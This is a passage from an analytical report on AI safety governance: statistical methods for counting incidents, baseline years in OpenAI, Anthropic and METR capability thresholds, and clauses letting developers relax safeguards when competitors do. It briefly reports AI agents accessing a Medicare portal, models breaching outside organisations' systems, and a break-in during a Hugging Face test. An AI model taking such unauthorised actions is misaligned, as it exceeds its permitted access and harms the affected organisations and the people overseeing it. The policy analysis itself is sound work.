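A new legal duty to report raises the number of reports, just as a new reporting button does. From 1 January 2027, California's emergency services office has to report to the legislature every year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the second report lists more incidents than the first, the reason may be that developers have learned what the law requires. The number of reports can also fall for administrative reasons. The EU code lets a company include several similar incidents in one report, so an authority that counts reports will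 count fewer incidents than occurred.

Comparing minor incidents with severe ones can help show whether a rise in reports comes from better reporting or more harm. People are likely to notice a death or a long power cut even without an easy way to report it. If minor reports double while severe incidents stay level, better reporting is the more likely explanation. This only works where severe incidents are common enough to show a trend, and for most AI systems they are too rare.

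Two separate sources of reports also make it possible to estimate how many incidents both have missed. Suppose a company finds 30 incidents in its logs during one quarter, users report 20, and 12 appear in both lists:

1. The logs contain 12 of the 20 incidents that users reported, or 60%.
2. If the logs also contain 60% of all incidents, the total is 30/0.6, or 50.
3. The two lists together contain 30 + 20 − 12, or 38 different incidents, so about 12 are missing from both.

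Ecologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to estimate animal populations. The estimate is correct only if being in one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. In practice, dramatic failures tend to appear in both, which makes the estimate too low. It is still better than treating the 38 known incidents as the total. Signatories of the EU code already have to search media reports and incident databases, so they should have a second list to compare with their own.

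### Why counts need a measure of use

Even a complete count of incidents can mislead if the amount of use changes. The expected number λ should then be the old rate per use multiplied by the current number of uses. Suppose the X-ray tool had 20 complaints from 100,000 scans a month in the reference period, and consider two later months:

| | Scans | Complaints | Complaints per 10,000 scans | Limit adjusted for use |
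|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference period | 100,000 | 20 | 2.0 | 33.4 |
| More hospitals join | 200,000 | 35 | 1.75 | 59.0 |
| Some hospitals leave | 50,000 | 20 | 4.0 | 19.5 |

In the second row, 35 complaints exceed the old limit of 33.4 even though the tool has improved slightly. In the third row, the rate of complaints has doubled but the count is unchanged, so only the adjusted limit reveals a problem.

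The number of scans is an obvious measure of use for an X-ray tool, but a measure for a general-purpose model is harder to choose. An agent that works for hours with internet access has far more opportunity to break into a computer than a chatbot that answers a question about cooking, so counting each as one use would hide that difference. Separate counts for agent tasks and conversations would be more informative. The counts should include the developer's own tests, since the break-in at Hugging Face happened during one.

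The incident reports that the AI laws require don't include usage figures. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to the statute's text at CounselStack. Signatories of the EU code must provide more detail, including the chain of events and the root cause, but they don't have to include a measure of use either. An authority can therefore count incidents but can't calculate a rate unless it gets usage figures separately. Outsiders have even less information in California, because the California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law.

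Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent incidents, in which companies could combine and anonymise the details. They propose this mainly to reduce the burden on companies, but if the reports also stated the amount of use, authorities could calculate an expected rate from them. The New York Department of Financial Services has broad powers to make rules under the RAISE Act, so it may be able to ask for these figures without a new law.

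### When nobody has noticed the incidents

All the deadlines in the table of laws begin when the company learns of the incident. They don't limit how long the company may take to discover it, and in two prominent cases in 2026, discovery took months.

In June, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August. Even if New York's 72-hour deadline had been in force and had covered the incident, the 72 hours would not have started until then.

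In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached the systems of outside organisations, in incidents dating back to April. A chart of these incidents by disclosure date would show none from April to June and then a sudden rise in July, whereas a chart by occurrence date would show them starting in April. An authority that receives late reports should therefore store both dates and recalculate its earlier counts. The EU code helps because it asks for the start and end dates of each incident.

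In both cases, no incident was on record because nobody had yet discovered it. An expected rate based only on the incidents known in the spring of 2026 would therefore have been too low for that period, and later improvements in monitoring would have looked like a deterioration in safety. The two disclosures aren't enough to correct the rate, because the number of incidents still undiscovered is unknown.

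The formula for the limit also fails when the reference period contains no known incidents, because it gives a limit of zero. A better calculation uses the share of incidents, d, that the monitoring would catch. If the company has found none, the true average for the period could be as high as about 3/d, at 95% confidence. That is three incidents if monitoring catches all of them and 15 if it catches one in five. At either average, the chance of finding none would be e⁻³, or about 5%.

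Reporting duties can discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty depends on what a company's risk assessment finds, and the law sets no minimum standards for that assessment, the company has an incentive to do it badly or skip it. A company that monitors thoroughly will report more incidents than a careless competitor and may look more dangerous. Publishing the share of incidents that each company's monitoring catches would make the comparison fairer.

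A company can estimate the share of incidents its monitoring staff find by staging harmless ones without warning them, much as a team plants a decline in a backtest. If it stages 20 and the staff find four, the estimate is one in five. But with so few tests, the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, so a quarter with no known incidents could be consistent with an average of seven real incidents per quarter or with an average of 50.

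## Which reference years do capability thresholds use, and does the choice matter?

Companies report incidents after they happen, but AI developers also try to act earlier by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they will apply stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the point at which a model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon.

Many capability thresholds need a baseline, just as monitoring alarms do, although they are meant to detect a rise rather than a decline. A developer can only judge how much a model helps by comparing it with other tools, and how fast progress is by comparing it with an earlier rate. Several frameworks specify a calendar year for these comparisons. If models were already very helpful in that year, or progress was already fast, a later rise will look small and the safeguards may come too late.

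### Which thresholds contain a date?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. At High, OpenAI requires stronger security, and for weapons and cyberattacks it also requires safeguards against misuse before release. At Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

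Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has similar thresholds. So does a template for developers whose models are well behind the best, METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. (METR is a research organisation that tests AI models.) These are the thresholds that use an earlier period as their baseline:

| Threshold | Baseline | What crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, weapons, High | Tools available in 2021 | Meaningful help for novices in making known biological or chemical weapons |
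| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Help worth as much as a good mid-career engineer for every researcher |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | Speed of progress in 2024 | A new model generation in a fifth of the time, for several months |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Best AI models of 2023 | Replacing one of a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| Anthropic, AI research, until early 2026 | Average progress from 2018 to 2024 | Two years of progress in one |
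| Anthropic, AI research, July 2026 | Expected progress, and the fastest sustained progress without much AI help | Twice as fast as both |
| METR's template | Best models of early 2024 | Reaching any of a list of test scores set below that level |

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement also has an alternative test, a research agent better than any human scientist, which needs no date.

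Some of these years are only examples. Anthropic mentions 2023 in a footnote, and METR writes "for example" beside early 2024 and leaves the scores blank for each developer to fill in. Some of the reference scores METR prints next to the blanks come from later models. On BioLP-Bench, a test of biology laboratory protocols, the template lists 20% for GPT-4o and 33% for o1, which OpenAI released in late 2024. The average expert scores 38.4%. A developer that used the o1 score as a guide would have a late 2024 baseline labeled "early 2024", and a model could get much closer to the experts before anyone tested it properly.

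OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks don't use a reference year. A model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. This is an absolute upper limit, just as a classifier's floor is an absolute lower limit, and it can't go out of date in the way a reference year can. But it still depends on what counts as well protected, which will change as defenders use AI to fix their software.

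This threshold led OpenAI to start rewriting its Preparedness Framework in 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI announced the rewrite in August because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had partly drawn up in 2023. OpenAI was still using the old thresholds on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* rated the Astra model as Critical for cyberattacks under the April 2025 framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety reviews at each stage of training and release, but OpenAI does not appear to have published replacement thresholds by then.

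### Is the internet a fair substitute for the tools of 2021?

OpenAI's weapons threshold concerns uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with a stated set of other tools. OpenAI uses all the tools available in 2021 for this comparison, before chatbots such as ChatGPT.

It is hard to run an experiment with the tools of 2021. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people in which the comparison group could use only the internet. That baseline is sensible and practical, but it differs from OpenAI's 2021 baseline. The internet of the mid-2020s has newer guides, better software and a lot of AI-written text. People who use it will probably do better than people with 2021 tools would, so the same AI model will appear to help less.

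Suppose novices complete a laboratory task 20% of the time with 2021 tools, 30% of the time with today's internet, and 36% of the time with a new AI model. The model's uplift is 16 percentage points against the 2021 baseline and 6 points against today's internet. A trial with 153 people in two nearly equal groups would have about a 61% chance of finding a statistically significant effect if the true difference were 16 points, and about a 12% chance if it were 6. A trial that finds no significant uplift over today's internet is therefore only weak evidence that the model stays below a threshold defined against 2021 tools.

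Researchers could get closer to 2021 conditions by blocking AI tools and every page published since then, but participants would still know whatever they had learned from AI. Researchers could also estimate separately how much the blocked tools and pages help by giving one group the restricted internet and another the full one, but the extra group would make the trial larger and more expensive.

The old baseline is worth this trouble because small gains add up. If five successive models each raise novices' success rate by 4 points, taking it from 20% to 40% in total, no single release looks alarming next to its predecessor, but the rate is double what it was with 2021 tools. Biocreep is the same problem with small losses instead of gains, and a fixed baseline prevents both.

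Anthropic's 2023 baseline includes models about as capable as GPT-4, so any help those models gave doesn't count as uplift. This probably makes little difference for Anthropic's own threshold, since no 2023 model could replace a world-leading weapons specialist. It would matter more for a threshold about novices, because even an early chatbot could explain a basic laboratory method.

If the reference year stays fixed at 2021, a growing part of the measured uplift will be help that anyone could get without the new model, because ordinary tools improve. The threshold then describes the total change since that year rather than what the newest model adds.

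### How Anthropic moved its baseline

Anthropic's threshold for AI research compares rates of progress, and its baseline has changed several times. The March 2025 version of the policy measured progress by effective training compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. It estimated the average growth from early 2018 to early 2024 as

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35 times a year

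The yearly growth of about 35 times is the product of three factors: 4.2 for growth in the computing power used to train leading models, 2.8 for better algorithms, and 3 for improvements made after the main training. A model would cross the threshold if it led to two years of such growth in one year. That is 35², or about 1,200 times, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

The factor of 3 was an informal estimate. If the true value was 2, average growth was about 24 times a year and the threshold should have been about 550. If it was 5, the threshold should have been about 3,500. Any error in the yearly baseline is squared in the threshold, so a modest disagreement about the years before 2024 changes the threshold a lot.

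Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced the calculation with the phrase "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean two things, and in April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve overall, not the productivity of researchers.

A developer that measured productivity could report a doubling long before the pace of progress doubled. Suppose a researcher spends three days writing the code for an experiment and then waits four days for it to run. AI that halves the writing time cuts the cycle from 7 days to 5.5, so research goes 1.27 times as fast. Even if the writing took no time, the cycle would still take four days, and research would go only 1.75 times as fast.

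The July 2026 version of the policy no longer names the years. Anthropic now considers the threshold reached if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically. Acceleration has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions to the research.
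2. It is plausible that automation is responsible for a substantial part of the doubling.

A footnote gives an example with rounder numbers than the old version's. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, their combined growth is ninefold. Doubling the rate fits two years of that growth into one, which makes it 81-fold.

Using the fastest earlier rate makes the threshold harder to reach than using the average. Like the Drift Detection Method, which compares a classifier with its best result so far, this approach can be skewed by chance. Suppose the measured rate of progress varies randomly by 20% from one generation to the next. The fastest of 18 single generations would on average look about 36% faster than normal. If Anthropic averages the generations in groups of three, the fastest of the six groups would look only about 15% faster. The three-generation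 rule therefore removes more than half of the bias, but it requires a longer record from before AI started to help.

The other part of the first condition is the rate Anthropic would expect. According to its changelog, the July revision settled how to treat cases where progress stays constant or slows down but would have been much slower without AI tools. Suppose an index of AI capabilities has risen by 10 points a year, and a chip shortage would have cut that to 5 this year, but AI tools make up the loss and the index rises by 10 again. Progress is then twice what it would have been without AI tools, but the same as in past years.

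Anthropic would not treat this as crossing the threshold, because the same factors could go on cancelling out, in which case progress would continue at its current rate rather than accelerate. That is a fair reading of a threshold meant to catch runaway self-improvement, but if the chip shortage ended and the tools still doubled the rate, the index would start rising by 20 points a year with very little warning. Anthropic could reduce this risk by publishing its estimate of the rate without AI, even in years when the threshold isn't near. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

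### A test on METR's doubling times

METR's measurements of January 2026 give a rough indication of how much the choice of reference years matters. METR estimates the length of task that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person, and calculates how quickly this length doubles for the leading models. The doubling time was 89 days for the series since 2024, 131 days for the series since 2023, and 196 days for the full series, which starts in 2019.

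The table treats each period in turn as the baseline and shows the doubling time that a developer would have to observe before calling progress twice or five times as fast:

| Baseline period | Doubling time | Twice as fast | Five times as fast | Recent rate (89 days) compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 98 days | 39 days | 2.2 times as fast |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 66 days | 26 days | 1.5 times as fast |
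| Since 2024 | 89 days | 45 days | 18 days | The same |

A twofold threshold would already have been crossed with the longest baseline, but not with the other two. The models are the same in every row, so the difference comes entirely from the baseline's starting year. A fivefold threshold is further away in every row, but the doubling time it requires still ranges from 39 days down to 18.

The comparison is also unfair to the longer baselines, because both of them include the fast period that they are supposed to judge. This is the same fault as a reference period that contains some of the decline. Suppose the full series covers seven years and the fast period is the last two. At 196 days per doubling, seven years contain about 13 doublings. The last two years account for about 8 of them, which leaves 5 for the first five years, or one a year. Against that baseline, the recent rate is about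 four times as fast instead of 2.2. (METR fits a line through the models' results and doesn't add up doublings, so this is only approximate.)

The same calculation doesn't work for the series since 2023, because it leaves almost no progress for 2023 itself. This is probably because a single year contains few leading models, so one strong release near its start can make the rest of the year look flat. A year may be a long enough reference period for a classifier that handles 500 cases a week, but it is very short for an industry that produces a handful of leading models in that time.

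METR later revised its values, but this doesn't change the growth rate much. If the newest models' task lengths were 20% lower, growth over the last two years would be about a third of a doubling smaller, and the doubling time would rise from 89 days to about 93. The recent rate would still be more than twice that of the full series.

None of this shows that anyone crossed Anthropic's threshold, because task length is only one measure of ability, while Anthropic's policy refers to capabilities overall and doesn't name an index. METR's figures also don't show why progress sped up. Under the July version of the policy, Anthropic would first have to decide whether AI had already contributed significantly to research since 2024. If it hadn't, the 89-day doubling time counts as the fastest earlier rate, and the threshold is a doubling time of about 45 days. If it had, the baseline has to come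 from before 2024, and 89 days could be fast enough. An early judgement that AI isn't helping much therefore makes the threshold permanently harder to reach.

### A measure on which 2024 was a slow year

The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of year. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures for its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text in data it has not seen (lower is better). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge below 0.8.

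In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved hugely up to GPT-6.2. OpenAI's main models hardly improved on this measure in 2024, although the leading models improved quickly on METR's measure from 2024 onwards. Perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, and thezvi concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages and from models that reason before they answer.

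If OpenAI applied its fivefold test to perplexity with 2024 as the reference year, the baseline improvement would be close to zero, so small measurement errors would change the ratio a lot. Suppose perplexity improved by 0.02 in the reference year and by 0.10 in a later one, which is five times as fast. If the first improvement was really 0.03, the ratio is 3.3, and if it was 0.01, the ratio is 10. Errors of that size are quite possible. OpenAI says that its test data are limited, and its models split text into pieces in different ways, which can shift the scores. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement, although thezvi doubts it.

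Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers agree on perplexity levels they won't go beyond until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a stated milestone. A fixed level needs no reference year or ratio, so it avoids the problems above.

A perplexity limit has other problems. Somebody has to choose the level, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. He expects more new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be. The limit would also have missed almost everything that happened in the three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Pachocki wants the limits to include other measurements, and the record of those years is a strong reason to require them.

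### How can a developer tell whether AI caused the acceleration?

Progress can speed up because a company has bought more chips or hired more people, but Anthropic's policy excludes acceleration caused by headcount, computing power or general productivity. A developer can separate out these causes by splitting the acceleration into parts, much as the case-mix calculation split a rise in the error rate.

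In the policy's own example, growth by a factor of 9 is a normal year and growth by a factor of 81 is a doubled rate, so the excess is a factor of 9. Suppose computing power grew by a factor of 9 instead of 3 because the company spent more, and algorithmic efficiency also grew by a factor of 9 instead of 3. Each contributes a factor of 3 to the excess, so on a logarithmic scale, spending explains half of the acceleration and better algorithms explain the other half. Some of the algorithmic improvement may be due to AI, and some to newly hired researchers or to larger experiments that the extra chips made possible.

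AI might then be responsible for anything from none to half of the acceleration. Whether this meets the second condition depends on how one reads "plausible" and "substantially", and the policy gives no minimum share. "Plausible" is a low standard of proof, which is sensible because a developer would have to wait a long time for certainty. But two careful people could apply the same sentence to the same data and disagree.

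In 2026, OpenAI reported that its perplexity curve had improved steeply that year. According to Free Press Journal, it attributed the improvement mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. OpenAI also said that AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. The explanation may well be right, since research takes years to pay off. But it is also the explanation that keeps a company furthest from its threshold, and outsiders can't check it without the underlying figures.

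Judgement plays a large part at Anthropic too. Its earlier policy had a lower threshold, the ability to automate the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out with confidence was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Acting as though a threshold might have been crossed is a good response when it can't be settled by measurement.

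A developer could get better evidence by asking randomly chosen research teams to work without AI tools, or with last year's, for a few weeks and comparing their output with that of the other teams. This trial would resemble withholding a hospital model's predictions from a random group of patients, but without the ethical problem. It would measure productivity, which exaggerates the effect on progress when experiments take a long time to run. The result would therefore be an upper estimate, but one based on a proper comparison group.

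The experiment can't recreate OpenAI's 2024 baseline, though. Researchers in 2024 already used some AI tools, so a team with none is the wrong comparison. People who have since handed most of their programming to AI may also be slower without it than they were in 2024, which would make the tools look more useful than they are. Many of OpenAI's current staff joined after 2024 and have no baseline from that year. Unless OpenAI measured its researchers' output in 2024 and kept the results, applying the High threshold for self-improvement depends on people's memories of how fast they used to work.

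### Does the fivefold test trigger too late?

Critics argued in May 2026 that OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement would trigger too late to be useful. One of its two tests requires a research agent better than any human scientist, by which time the acceleration of AI development would be well under way. The other requires developers to produce a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is a step like the one from o1 to o3 taking four weeks, which puts the 2024 baseline at about 20 weeks.

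Suppose "several months" means six. At five times the 2024 rate, OpenAI would make two and a half years' worth of progress during the test. If the rate first took a year to climb exponentially from normal to fivefold, that year would add another two and a half years' worth. OpenAI would then halt development 18 months after the acceleration began, having made as much progress as it would in five years at the 2024 rate.

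A twofold test like Anthropic's, applied to the same climb and the same baseline, would trigger after about five months. The developer would have made seven or eight months' worth of progress. Most of the difference comes from the waiting period. Anthropic's policy lets it act on a rate that it expects, whereas OpenAI's seems to require one that it has already sustained. (The wording is "sustainably for several months", so OpenAI could perhaps decide sooner that the rate was going to last.)

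The best reply is that OpenAI intends the Critical threshold to follow an earlier warning, High. OpenAI describes High as the point at which self-improvement may be beginning, and says it needs to have made significant progress on its safety and security investments by then. Crossing Critical also stops development, while crossing Anthropic's twofold threshold mainly brings more security work, more monitoring and outside review. Stopping development is much more drastic, so it makes sense to demand stronger evidence first, just as a hospital sets a wider control limit when each investigation takes a clinician off the ward.

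Measurement error supports the reply. The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated how long better algorithms take to halve the computing power that training requires, and its 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. If a developer knew both its 2024 rate of progress and its current rate with that precision, and the two errors were independent, the true ratio between the rates could differ from the measured ratio by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured doubling could then be anything from a slight slowdown to a 4.5-fold acceleration, while a measured fivefold rise would mean that the rate had at least doubled. An alarm set to go off at a measured doubling would give many false alarms, and a company that had already stopped work for false alarms would be reluctant to stop again.

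A weak point in the reply is that it relies on the High threshold for early warning. At High, the self-improvement row of the framework requires only stronger security controls, and it uses a 2024 baseline that OpenAI probably can't reconstruct. If OpenAI doesn't notice that a model has reached High, the next test is the fivefold one for Critical, where the critics' arithmetic applies in full. The critics also object that the framework doesn't define a generation or say how to tell whether two advances are equally large, so OpenAI could miss Critical as well.

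A threshold between the two would deal with much of this. A developer that suspected a doubling could bring in outside evaluators and slow its largest training runs without stopping them, since a false alarm at that level would be tolerable. Anthropic says it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements.

The critics would rather drop the comparison with 2024. They propose that development should halt when METR's measure of task length reaches two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to produce a paper for a leading conference, and that an independent body should decide when this has happened. They acknowledge that two months is somewhat arbitrary. But everyone would know the limit in advance, and a company couldn't move it by reinterpreting the past. Measuring it would require tests made of tasks that take people two months each.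 These are slow and expensive to build, so work on them would have to start well before models reach the limit.

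## May the baseline rise with what other developers release?

OpenAI's baseline for biological and chemical weapons stays at 2021 whatever its competitors do, but the safeguards it requires above that threshold can change. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weak safeguards, people who want to build a weapon can use that one, and OpenAI might decide that strict safeguards on its own model no longer achieve much. This argument relies on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, including other developers' models. Under this argument, the baseline is whatever the rest of the industry has released, so a careless release raises it for everyone.

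### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deals with a competitor that develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, which in practice means lowering them. It sets three conditions:

1. OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
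2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical models, but it only lets OpenAI relax its safeguards, which would still have to be more protective than the competitor's.

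A less noticed passage has no such conditions. Before a release, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders, assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient. Among other factors, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. A competitor's model could therefore influence OpenAI's decision without any public announcement.

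### When would Anthropic pause?

Anthropic's older policy required specific safeguards at each level of capability. Williams and Freund describe its commitment to pause as part of that system in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The aim was to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

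The new policy makes some commitments depend on competitors. The two commitments to delay apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. As of July 2026, Anthropic's position was as follows:

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
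| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary |
| At least one close competitor has not contained the risk, or nobody knows | No commitment to delay |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The third row covers the cases that the first two leave out. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in these cases too, but that is a much weaker promise. The risk is probably highest in these cases.

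People disagree about how much of this was new. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, points out that earlier versions already let the company revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A commenter on the post replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the old policy was binding. Both can be true, since a company can reserve the right in writing to change a promise and still give people the impression that it won't.

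Anthropic also has a procedure for arguments from marginal risk. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its models. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, the report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how this affected the decision, discuss the benefits of continuing, and describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to state when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. This statement keeps readers aware of the total risk, and OpenAI's clause doesn't require it.

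### Google DeepMind, Meta and the EU code

Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that some safeguards do much less good if only one company uses them, and that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. This provision is broader than OpenAI's clause and lists no conditions.

Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework counts a model's risk as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a competitor's model already made the attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model wasn't unique. OpenAI says Meta's framework partly inspired its criteria for choosing which risks to track, but OpenAI's criteria exclude this argument because they measure risk against the harm people could already cause with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and without frontier AI.

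The EU code of practice also lets a developer rely on an earlier model, but on much stricter terms. If a new model is similarly safe to a reference model for a given risk, or safer, the developer can skip some of the work on that risk, including the outside evaluation the code otherwise requires. The reference model will normally have gone through the code's full risk assessment and been found to have acceptable risks. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other good reason to doubt its safety. The new model may not score more than negligibly higher on relevant tests of dangerous abilities, or create a materially different route to harm.

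These terms make it hard to use a competitor's closed model as the reference, because outsiders rarely know enough about it. They also seem to prevent a chain of small losses like the one that can build up across a single developer's versions. A model that passed only by comparison hasn't gone through the full assessment, so it shouldn't qualify as the next reference. The terms differ from a marginal-risk clause mainly in requiring the reference to be safe, whereas under OpenAI's clause the comparison is with a model that OpenAI considers badly protected.

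### The case for following the industry

Suppose 100 people try to misuse a model and its safeguards stop 90 of them. If 72 of those 90 can get the same help from a competitor's unprotected model, the safeguards prevent only 18 cases of misuse. A developer that spends heavily on these safeguards then gets a small reduction in harm.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs. A competitor without such monitoring can use that computing power for training. Some protections may be impossible for one company to build alone. According to a report by the research organisation RAND, which Anthropic cites, security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

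Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive at the company said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

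The argument from substitution is strong when a competitor has published a model's weights, because nobody can recall them. It is weaker when people can use the model only through the competitor's own service. The competitor could fix or withdraw that model at any time, and any developer that had lowered its safeguards because of it would then lose its justification. OpenAI's clause treats the two cases alike and sets no date for reviewing the lowered safeguards.

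The argument about leadership is harder to test. It works only if the developer making it is more careful than the others, and every developer has an incentive to believe this about itself.

### How small increases multiply

If the competitor in the earlier example adds equally good safeguards, it stops about 65 of the 72 people who would have switched, so the two companies together stop about 83 of the original 100. This assumes that the second set of safeguards works as well on people who have already failed to get past the first. Each company can correctly say that its own safeguards would stop only 18 people while the other has none, but if both leave out safeguards for that reason, they stop nobody.

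The same reasoning can also be repeated. Suppose each developer may release a model if it raises the total risk by at most 10% over the level at the time. After ten rounds the risk is

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times

the original level. If the chance of a catastrophe was 1% a year at the start, the first release adds 0.1 percentage points and the tenth adds 0.24, because 10% of a larger risk is a larger amount. Five developers that each released two models a year would get through ten rounds in a year.

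The figure of 2.6 depends on several assumptions. Each release uses the whole allowance, each developer compares with the latest level of risk, and nothing else reduces the risk in the meantime. The table shows what happens when one of these changes:

| Assumption | Risk after ten rounds (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| Each release adds 10% of the latest level | 2.6 |
| Each release adds 10% of the original level | 2.0 |
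| Each release adds 5% of the latest level | 1.6 |
| Each release adds 10%, but better defences then cut the total by 5% | 1.6 |
| All releases together may add at most 10% of the original level | 1.1 |

The calculation shows that a rule limiting each step doesn't limit the total, however reasonable each step looks. Only the rule in the last row limits the total, because it uses a fixed baseline. The calculation doesn't predict that the risk will rise by 2.6 times. The risk could even fall if new models mainly replaced more dangerous ones, or if they helped defenders more than attackers.

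In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi makes the related objection that Anthropic has largely given up hard commitments and now relies on arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic itself, though he credits it for admitting this openly. A developer under commercial pressure can usually find a reasonable argument for one more small step.

### Do the conditions stop the climb?

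Defenders of OpenAI's clause can reply that its conditions rule out this kind of creep. The requirement to confirm the competitor's behaviour is probably the most effective condition at present. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that it increasingly makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A company that doesn't know this can't rigorously confirm that a competitor's safeguards are worse, so it shouldn't be able to use the clause.

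But the clause doesn't require independent confirmation. OpenAI would assess the competitor itself, and it has an interest in the answer. The barrier would also get lower if developers became more open about their safeguards, because OpenAI could more easily confirm that a competitor's were weak.

Anthropic's commitments to delay don't apply when it lacks evidence about competitors, whereas OpenAI's strict safeguards stay in place when it lacks such evidence. The Anthropic commitment that depends on all competitors having contained the risk is especially hard to trigger. If Anthropic were 90% sure that each of four competitors had contained the risk, and the four were independent, it would be only 66% sure that all of them had.

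If developers publicly disclose each time they lower their safeguards, outsiders can add up the successive reductions, and a government or a company's customers might then object. But disclosure can also help the next developer justify a reduction. If OpenAI announced that it had weakened its safeguards, a competitor with a similar clause could cite the announcement as the confirmation it needs to weaken its own.

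The third condition prevents one version of this, because two developers that must each stay more protective than the other can't take turns undercutting each other. A developer without such a rule has to undercut the others first. The least careful developer then sets the minimum for the rest, and that minimum may be very low. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of attempts at misuse and the competitor's stopped 50%, this condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 51%, and the share of attempts that succeed would rise from 5% to 49%. Even if the safeguards stayed at 51%, each new model could do more harm when they failed.

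Only the first condition concerns the total risk, and OpenAI doesn't define a "meaningful" increase or say from what date to measure it. If OpenAI measured every change from a fixed date, the condition would stop the risk from continuing to rise. If it measured each change from the risk just before, ten successive increases of 10% could all meet the condition.

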